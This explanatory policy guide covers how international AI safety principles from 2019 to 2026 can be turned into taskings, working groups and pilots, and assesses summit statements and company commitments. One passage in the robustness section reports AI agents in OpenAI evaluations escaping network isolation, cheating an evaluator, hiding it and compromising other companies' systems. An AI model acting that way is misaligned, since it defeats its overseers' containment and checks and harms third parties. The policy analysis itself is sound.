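# Turning international AI safety principles into practice: taskings, working groups and pilots

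## What taskings, working groups and pilots are, and which AI principles they serve

International AI safety principles are statements that groups of governments agree, usually at a summit, about how companies and states should build, test and control artificial intelligence. Governments have issued them regularly since 2019. Most are non-binding, and most don't specify who should act, by when or how. Officials can use taskings, working groups and pilots, which all predate AI policy, to provide these details. A tasking sets out who must deliver and when, a working group decides how, and a pilot tests whether the product works before it is widely adopted.

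### The terms

A **principle** is an agreed statement of what should happen that doesn't specify who will do what by when. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments affirmed that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, as quoted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023). That statement sets no specific action or deadline. A **commitment** goes further because a government or company publicly promises to do something itself. It may still lack a date, and often only the promiser checks on it.

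A **tasking** is an instruction from leaders or ministers to a named body to deliver something, usually by a date. At Hiroshima in 2023, for example, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up talks on generative AI by the end of that year. A tasking has force because the recipient answers to whoever issued it. Leaders can therefore task their own ministers, but in a communiqué they can only invite a private company to act.

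A **working group** consists of officials or experts who must produce a stated result for a larger body. Its **named lead** is the country, institution or person publicly responsible for the work. A document called the terms of reference sets the group's mandate, members, product, deadline and way of making decisions. Diplomats also use "working group" for standing forums that meet all year and may produce no more than a few paragraphs for a declaration.

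A **scoped pilot** is a trial with a limited question, set of participants and duration, which its organisers run to inform a decision they have stated in advance. The US State Department planned something close to this in July 2026 under Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for verifying and speeding up shipments that starts with Panama's ports and customs authorities and adds other member economies in a second phase if the first succeeds. The participants and the decision are clear, but the pilot would also need an end date and a definition of success to be fully scoped.

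### One principle, three instruments

For example, nine governments might agree at a summit that AI developers should report serious incidents to the authorities. They can all sign because the principle doesn't specify which authority to notify, how soon, or whether a model that escapes a test environment for ten minutes counts as a serious incident.

Suppose the leaders now add one sentence telling their digital ministers to deliver a common incident form by 30 June. The nine ministers then have a specific task, and anyone can check on 1 July whether the form exists.

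The ministers delegate drafting the form to officials from four of the nine countries, name one ministry as lead, and write a page of terms of reference. The terms require a single form and a draft by 31 March, and they send disputes back to the ministers. Within a month the officials discover a disagreement that the principle had obscured. Two of the four governments want to grade incidents on a three-level scale and two want five levels, and neither pair can show that its scale works.

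So the lead runs a six-week pilot in which three companies write up twenty past incidents and two government offices separately grade each one on both scales. The ministers have said beforehand that they will adopt a scale if the two offices give the same grade to at least sixteen of the twenty incidents. If both scales pass, they will adopt the one with more matching grades, and if neither does, they will postpone the form. The offices agree on eleven incidents with the five-level scale and seventeen with the three-level one, so the ministers adopt the three-level form in June.

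The result is much smaller than what the process started with, which is normal. The nine governments now have a form, but they still have not decided what an authority should do after reading one. The sequence could also have failed earlier. Nobody would have been waiting for the officials' draft without a tasking, and the two camps would have interpreted the pilot's numbers in opposite ways if the decision rule had not been set beforehand.

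### How a summit process works

Leaders' summits last a day or two, but preparing the declaration takes most of a year. In the G20, whose members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, each leader appoints a "sherpa", a personal representative who negotiates the final documents. Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026), which reports a press conference by Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, shows the usual order. Experts consult first, then ministers meet. The host government drafts a declaration from what they agreed, and the sherpas negotiate it line by line. For the 2026 summit, they reached that stage in Washington on 1–2 October.

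The G7 and G20 presidencies rotate every year, and neither forum has a permanent secretariat. The host's civil servants run the process, so a great deal depends on the host. When the United States took over the G20 in December 2025, it cut the forum's working groups from sixteen to four, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). It also announced that it would not invite South Africa, the previous host, to any meeting during its presidency, as Martí Noticias reported in *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. Agafonov objected that the G20 works by consensus and that no single country may decide who takes part; South Africa was still excluded. Consensus protects members against wording they dislike, but it did not stop the host from deciding who could attend or abolishing working groups.

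The AI summits that began at Bletchley are looser still, with no treaty behind them. Each host has reshaped the event, and the AI Safety Summit of 2023 had become the AI Action Summit by 2025 and the AI Impact Summit by 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the unusual format with early results, including companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But it calls the series an "improvised sequence" and says organisers should settle the hosting arrangement, form of secretariat, participants, agenda and frequency of meetings. The case is persuasive for anyone who wants follow-through, because a tasking with a fourteen-month deadline falls due under the next host, who did not issue it and may not support it. Even within the G7, a process can lose leaders' attention. In May 2026 ministers updated the reporting framework that grew out of Hiroshima,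 but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention it.

### The statements, from 2019 to November 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 drew its AI Principles from them. In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, G20 digital ministers each committed to advance the G20 principles "in accordance with national priorities" (Eye of Riyadh, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*). Each member can therefore decide how much the commitment requires.

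The Bletchley summit shifted the focus to frontier models and testing. China, the European Union and the UK were among those that signed its declaration. Computer Weekly reports that the British minister Michelle Donelan announced the next two summits, in South Korea and France, at the opening. The meeting set no other firm timetable. At Seoul, on 21 May 2024, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union joined the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to a network of government AI safety institutes.

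The Paris summit in February 2025, co-chaired by France and India, again brought in more countries and covered a broader subject. It produced the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), on sustainable and inclusive AI. According to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries backed the declaration, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave a keynote there on 19 February, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026) summarises as largely about Franco-Indian cooperation and the global effects of AI.

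On 2 September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, issued a six-part statement together with *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Each of the three lists in the Carolina Principles opens with "We aim to", and none has a date. The guidelines are non-binding, as The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) notes. The same article reports that the ministers urged countries to avoid creating new AI regulators, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) repeats this in its headline. The documents' wording is milder, since ministers favour existing sector rules "where appropriate" and want new regulation to fill gaps. Neither document explicitly opposes new regulatory bodies.

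The ministerial statement that the G20 (2026) adopted alongside the principles has the most to offer on pilots. Members aim to pilot high-value uses of AI in public services, develop metrics for each, and use the results to decide what to scale up, which is close to the definition of a scoped pilot. But their purpose is adoption. The statement doesn't mention frontier models or incident reporting, and the closest it comes to a safety task is encouraging members to advance the science of measuring AI.

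**The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026.** Less than three weeks later, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a very different text at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories call on companies to develop safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

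The call improves on Bletchley by sorting its requests by addressee. However, it addresses the request for mandatory testing to companies, which can test their models but need a government to make testing mandatory. It also sets no dates. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the signatories neither founded an agency nor specified the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at launch. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day and repeated the request to explore an institution (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026), but he did not instruct anyone to do so.

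Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the European Union are G20 members whose leaders or ministers also endorsed this call. The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, since the G20 ministers allowed for "engagement in international discussions". Still, within the same month these governments endorsed both a preference for existing national frameworks and a possible new world institution, which was easy to do because the texts are so general.

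**The Paris call of 9 November 2026.** Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The fullest account of the result, the Paris Call for AI Safety, is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a communiqué from the Élysée, the French presidency. It divides the work by role:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating risks such as cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They will draw on the existing network of safety institutes.
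- Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warning of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated cooperation mechanism.
- Developers will disclose known capabilities, limits and risks, open their models to qualified independent experts, and install means of interrupting them.
- Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and policymakers undertake to clarify liability for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

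Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the six states that signed. All but France had already backed the September call. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended, as did the US Treasury secretary, but their countries are not among the six. The new development was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the same text as governments.

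Libnanews (2026) reported that the Élysée's announcement gave no timetable for carrying any of this out and no sanctions for failing to do so. The signatories may have agreed dates they did not announce. The repository is a concrete product, but it has no publicly known owner, host or opening date.

| Statement | Who is to act | By when | By what method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019), as G20 ministers endorsed them | Each G20 member | No date | Examples of national policies |
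| Bletchley (November 2023) | Frontier developers as a class; governments | Dates for the next summits only | Testing and evaluation, with no set procedure |
| Seoul (May 2024) | Governments and their safety institutes | No date | Sharing information and technical work |
| Paris (February 2025) | Signatories together | No date | Broad priorities |
| New Delhi (February 2026) | No assessment | No assessment | No assessment |
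| G20 ministers (2 September 2026) | Each member, in its own policy | No date | Pilots with metrics, for public services; regulatory sandboxes |
| Call for Control (21 September 2026) | Companies; governments and regional bodies; UN members | No date | Pre-deployment tests, independent evaluation, shared incident reports |
| Paris call (9 November 2026) | Developers, governments and researchers, by role | No date announced | Common evaluation framework, standard formats, public repository |

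Drafters have become better at saying who should act and have started to say how, but in seven years they have barely improved at saying when. They also nearly always name a category, such as developers or member states, when a tasking needs a specific organization.

### Miami and the dates after it

G20 leaders will next meet on 14–15 December 2026 at the Trump National Doral resort, as WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) confirmed on 23 November. The Carolina Principles will go to them for formal adoption, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Adoption would raise the text's status, but "we aim to" would become a tasking only if the leaders added an instruction for some body to deliver something.

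Recent news of the preparations has mostly been about the guest list. The myportal.gr article *ΗΠΑ*, citing Reuters, reports that Washington has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and that Britain, the 2027 host, has said informally that it plans to invite both institutions to its summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's presidency, according to Libnanews. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together all 193 member states, holds its second session in New York in May 2027.

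## Find out why a principle has not been acted on

Most AI statements since 2019 lack a named actor and a deadline, but adding them doesn't always help. Suppose leaders tell a safety institute to deliver a test for deceptive models by June. If nobody knows how to build one, the institute will miss the deadline or hand over something useless. Officials therefore have to find out why a principle stalled before they try to revive it.

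### Five causes of inaction

Inaction usually has one or more of five causes, and officials can detect each with a question.

| Cause | Question that detects it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is too vague to violate | Can people with opposing interests agree on an example of a breach? | A working group |
| No one is addressed | Who would have to explain themselves if nothing happened? | A tasking |
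| No one yet knows how to do it | Could a willing organisation with enough money comply tomorrow? | A pilot |
| Acting first is costly | Would an organisation that acted alone lose out to one that waited? | None of the three instruments |
| No one checks | Who would discover a failure, and how soon? | A tasking can name a checker, who may also need a legal right of access |

A working group can clarify wording, a tasking can specify who should act and a pilot can develop a method, but none of them removes the competitive disadvantage of acting first. A pilot may show that a measure takes less time than companies feared, perhaps two hours per incident report instead of two days. But a company that holds back a model for three months of testing still falls three months behind a rival that doesn't. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this pressure on AI labs' voluntary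 commitments, where rivals can undercut a lab that spends money on safety, and when one lab lowers its standards the others have a market reason to follow. Removing that pressure takes a rule that binds all the rivals at the same time, or a penalty for any that hold out.

Vague wording often hides a dispute about cost. Negotiators who can't agree on who should pay can still agree on "as appropriate", and a working group that later tries to define the phrase will restart their argument. Officials can find out early what each government objects to by asking whether it would accept the precise wording if all the others accepted it on the same day. If a government says yes, it objects only to going first, but if it says no, it objects to the content, and better drafting won't win it over.

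Companies may also say that no method exists for acting on a principle when their real objection is the cost. The simplest check is whether a competitor already acts on it.

### The OECD principle on robustness, security and safety

Under the OECD's 2024 revision of this principle, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lives. They should function appropriately and not pose unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. There should also be mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

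A recent incident helps to test the wording. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) summarises a brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about events at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

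The principle is too vague, at least for cases like this one, because its text doesn't settle whether OpenAI breached it. A critic would say that software which breaks into another company poses an unreasonable risk. A defender could reply that developers run such evaluations to find dangerous behaviour, and that the principle tolerates reasonable risks.

The principle is addressed to "AI actors", meaning everyone with an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it. The responsible actor is fairly obvious in the OpenAI incident, but less so when one company trains a model, another hosts it and a hospital uses it, because the text doesn't specify which of the three must be able to switch it off.

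People may know how to comply with one part of the principle but not another. Engineers have isolated computers from networks for decades, and although OpenAI's isolation failed, other engineers can study how. It is less clear that anyone knows how to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, said his company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means making AI that far exceeds human ability reliably pursue what people intend.

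The disadvantage of going first varies just as much. A company can keep records of training data and decisions fairly cheaply, but it can lose its lead if it delays a release until outside testers finish.

Nobody checks individual systems against the principle. The OECD compares its members' AI policies, and the UN panel writes scientific assessments, but neither can rule that a company's model violated the principle.

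All five causes apply, but to different parts of the text. Officials would do better to split the principle than to order someone to "implement" it. A working group could define adequate isolation for agents under test within months, and ministers could task a safety institute with inspecting it. Methods for controlling much more capable systems need research, then pilots once there is something to try. Delays to release need a rule that covers competitors. A body given all of this as one tasking with one deadline would probably deliver the records and postpone the rest.

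### What happened to the companies' promises

The best evidence on why principles are not acted on comes from commitments by AI companies. Researchers can compare these commitments with what the companies did, much as others score G7 and G20 governments on their summit promises.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

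Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because the wording was ambiguous. One commitment includes "protecting children", and Meta earned that point by partnering with two child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

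The commitments were also the same for very different companies, so some signatories that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights. And the White House created no mechanism for monitoring compliance, which Wang and colleagues consider the main design flaw.

The 53% is the share of promises for which the researchers could find public evidence, not the share that companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One of the paper's tables gives Palantir full marks here instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23%.) Without inspectors, outsiders can't tell whether a company scored zero because its security is poor or because it sensibly keeps the details secret.

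The Seoul summit of May 2024 better illustrates what a deadline adds. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the due date as the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, and the total reached twenty.

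Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight. Mistral AI later signed the Paris call of November 2026.

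Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a deadline with no penalty, and it helped that anyone could see whether a document existed. The contents of the documents are less encouraging. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

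Those numbers look worse than they are, since Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard and judged only the documents. A company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored.

Their most useful figure for diagnosis is the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The ceiling is 54% overall, three times the median. In risk governance, which covers who decides and who verifies, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies can already copy better practice there, so a lack of methods can't explain most of the gap. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 39%. Even the leading companies haven't worked out how to do much of this, so pilots would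 be more useful there.

Companies carried vague wording from the summit text into their own policies. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Many of the companies' frameworks use the same phrase, or "may consider", for important actions such as pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The signatories did make one firm promise, not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below a threshold, but each company sets its own threshold.

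xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. This doesn't prove that the company removed the thresholds because its model had crossed them, but the order of events is what one would expect if keeping them had become expensive. Several other companies assess their risks relative to what competitors are doing, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

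*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their own frameworks. At that point Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission external reviews. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 and committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Evaluators with that access could see much of what Wang and colleagues could not, such as how Anthropic protects its model weights.

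No official body has been responsible for checking whether summit promises as a whole are kept. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, promised in *Building Momentum*, published after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, to track what participants had agreed at each summit since 2023 and how far they had carried it out. It volunteered for this role, and some of its partners are companies whose promises it will track.

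### Whether reading a principle changes what people decide

When a principle is not acted on, organisations sometimes publicise it more widely or train staff to consult it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested a similar approach in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The code, from a professional society called the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), is supposed to guide ethical decisions in computing.

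The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", in each of 11 scenarios based mostly on real dilemmas, such as whether to copy work data onto a personal drive to keep working at home.

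McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. They repeated the analysis on only the students who had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's page, and again found none.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and even that gap wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the scenario about copying data, nearly all the students chose to stay at work with or without the code, so the code could hardly have improved their answers. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, and everyone reported what they would do, not what they had done. Several earlier studies in other fields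 found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, though others found no effect.

The same experiment also suggested that real cases might work better. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected inspections and reduced pollution only during them. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had said they would write such software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing to. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, so the students who knew about it may have differed in other ways. Still, a drafter could, with little effort, attach two or three real cases to a principle as examples of a breach, which would also make the principle less vague.

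Why might a code work for doctors and not for AI developers? Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) counts at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued principles for AI. They had largely converged on a set resembling the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for a patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argues that medicine has four supports for its principles which AI development lacks:

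- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. Developers often have to weigh users' interests against those of their employer.
- Medicine has a long professional history, and past cases have given its general words a more definite meaning.
- Doctors have proven methods for turning principles into practice.
- Courts and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

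These differences closely match the causes of inaction. The principles stay vague without past cases to clarify them, and no courts or licensing bodies check whether developers follow them. Conflicting loyalties make it hard for a developer to put users first. Mittelstadt compares two fields but doesn't measure how well principles work in either, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each difference matters. It does suggest that writing another set of principles would achieve little.

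### What principles are good for

Principles still give people shared terms, which a working group needs before it can argue about details. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. The Seoul language of risk thresholds and safeguards has spread too. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* reports that Chinese AI developers made similar commitments, including a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". Inside a company, a written code can also give an employee grounds to refuse an order.

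Voluntary texts can also become law. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Companies had first promised such frameworks voluntarily, and legislators had real examples to look at. A vague framework may still be hard to enforce, and the California law could give companies a reason to promise less.

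Voluntary commitments can also outlast the government that obtained them. Wang and colleagues point out that rescinding the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not undo the White House commitments.

### When high compliance means little

A principle that everyone follows may not have changed anything. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were answering scholars they called the managerial school, who had observed that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement. These scholars attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and recommended clearer procedures, technical help and openness over punishment.

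Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but not the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75% and then counts the mistakes at concerts. Her orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district with no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that her orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep. A better measure of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

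Deeper treaties also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and consider a treaty to lower it. Both gain if both comply, but each gains more for a while by cheating. If one cheats, the other withdraws its cooperation for a number of periods as punishment. The treaty holds only if the punishment costs the cheater at least as much as it gained:

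D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N)

A country gets C per period when both comply, D in the period when it cheats, and N per period during the punishment, which lasts T periods. The discount factor δ, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95, makes future losses count for less than present ones. As the tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut needs a punishment of only two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

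The historical cases that Downs and colleagues cite mostly fit their claim. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms agreement signed in 1979, let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Most of the reductions in ozone-depleting gases that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators more automatic. Arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they made deep cuts with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. They may be right, but this reply makes their claim harder to disprove.

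The dispute affects the choice of instrument. Working groups and pilots are managerial tools for dealing with ambiguity and limited capacity, and they may be enough if those are the real obstacles. But if governments or companies hold back because they would lose something by complying, Downs and colleagues give good reason to expect these tools to fail without a penalty for noncompliance.

Some of the AI companies' compliance does look shallow. All 16 companies fulfilled the White House indicator on reporting what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before it promised at Seoul to publish one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies. The first companies to sign also outscored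 those that joined later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices were already closer to the commitments.

When a principle appears to have worked, officials should ask what the signatories would have done anyway. Comparing their conduct in the year before and the year after they signed is a crude way to find out. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report on what they changed because of a commitment, for example six months after making it.

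Shallow agreements can still be worth having. Governments and companies mostly gain from using the same incident form, so little enforcement is needed once they have agreed on one. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks remain too high is much deeper. A company will be most tempted to break it when its model is finished and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

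## Write the tasking: who does what, by when

A tasking can revive a principle that stalled because nobody in particular had to act on it. Leaders can issue one in a sentence or two, and G7 leaders have done so on AI several times since 2023. Some of these taskings led to documents within months. Others led to meetings, or to work that officials may have planned anyway.

### The parts of a tasking

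At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, G7 leaders tasked "relevant Ministers" with "delivering a workplan on AI and energy, before the end of this year". *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) quotes the full text. A complete tasking needs an instructing body, a named actor, a verb, a deliverable, a date, resources, and a meeting that receives the result. The Kananaskis tasking is one of the best the G7 has written on AI, but it lacks two of these seven parts.

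Leaders are a suitable body to give this instruction, since ministers answer to them, but the sentence is less clear about who should act. "Relevant Ministers" leaves each government to decide which minister is relevant, and the energy, industry and digital ministers could each have left the plan to the others. The energy ministers did take it on, probably because the subject was clearly theirs.

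A tasking's verb and deliverable determine whether anyone can fail to carry it out. Ministers told to "explore", "consider" or "discuss" something can comply by holding a meeting about it, whereas ministers told to deliver a work plan have to produce a document. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which University of Toronto researchers use to score summit promises, similarly classes promises to consider, monitor, assess or reflect on something as weakly binding.

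The sentence includes a date, but no resources and no meeting to receive the document. Resources can mean money, staff, or the help of an organisation that already has both, such as the OECD. The leaders mentioned working with "international and industry partners" but didn't give anyone a budget. Without a meeting where somebody has to read the document and decide what to do with it, ministers can finish on time and publish a plan that nobody uses.

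### Rewriting a vague sentence

A year later, at Évian in France, the leaders agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models, as Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. The sentence covers three separate jobs and assigns none of them. The leaders could have taken just the third and written:

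> We task our digital ministers to deliver, by 30 November 2026, one written procedure for testing whether an AI model can carry out a cyberattack. Canada will lead the drafting. Each member will assign two specialists to the work full time until then. Our sherpas will receive the procedure at their last meeting of the year and decide whether members should adopt it.

This version is much narrower. It replaces "common standards" with one procedure for one danger, which about fifteen specialists might plausibly write in five months. Leaders who also wanted shared data and impartial evaluations would have to issue two more taskings.

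The deadline falls in November because France hosts the G7 only until the end of the year. If the work needs more than one presidency, leaders can ask for a usable first part by December and let the next host decide whether to continue.

Some governments that accepted the vague sentence would probably refuse the precise one. A negotiator could then offer a smaller deliverable, such as a side-by-side comparison of the test procedures that members already use. This would be less useful than a common procedure, but it would still be clear whether ministers had produced it. Weakening the verb to "explore a common procedure" would keep the larger goal in the text without obliging anyone to deliver it.

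### What the G7's AI taskings delivered

| Summit | Who | To do what | By when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Relevant ministers, through a working group | Set up the Hiroshima AI Process for discussions on generative AI | End of 2023 | The process, and later a code of conduct and a reporting framework |
| Apulia, 2024 | Labour ministers | Develop an action plan on AI at work | No date | An action plan the same year |
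| Kananaskis, 2025 | Relevant ministers | Explore investments to speed up AI adoption in the public sector | No date | No identified product |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Relevant ministers | Deliver a work plan on AI and energy | End of 2025 | A work plan in October |
| Évian, 2026 | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Further discuss the opportunities and risks of AI | No date | Possibly an agreement in October to hold exercises |

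None of these sentences names a meeting to receive the result or provides any money.

At Hiroshima, the G7 leaders told ministers to create the Hiroshima AI process "through a G7 working group", in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Strictly, the ministers only had to start a discussion by the end of the year, but the process went well beyond that. The G7's later texts refer to an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and to an OECD-run framework through which those organisations report on how they follow the code.

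Unlike the other four, the sentence named a working group and two organisations that could continue the work after Japan's presidency ended, which may explain some of the success. But generative AI was also the most discussed technology of 2023, so ministers might have produced a code even under a much worse tasking.

In the Apulia text, the leaders "ask" their labour ministers to develop an action plan, in a sentence with no date. But the next summit's text refers to a finished "2024 G7 Action Plan". A tasking can therefore work with a polite verb, at least when a specific group of ministers has a specific document to write.

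**Kananaskis.** Energy and environment ministers adopted the *G7 Energy and AI Work Plan* in Toronto on 30–31 October 2025, two months before it was due. By Kirton's count, it has 1,197 words and 21 commitments. The tasking was completely successful, but it produced more commitments that someone still has to carry out.

The same leaders issued the public-sector tasking in the same statement. Kirton wrote in December 2025 that ministers meeting in Montréal would implement it, but he didn't identify a product they had to bring. The ministers could comply by discussing investments. The leaders were more specific about the same subject elsewhere in the statement. They set up a G7 AI Network to write a roadmap for scaling up successful government projects and compile a catalogue of reusable AI tools, but they gave the network no deadline either.

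Neither of the 2025 taskings was about safety. Kirton counts 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement and finds that only eight recognise any risk.

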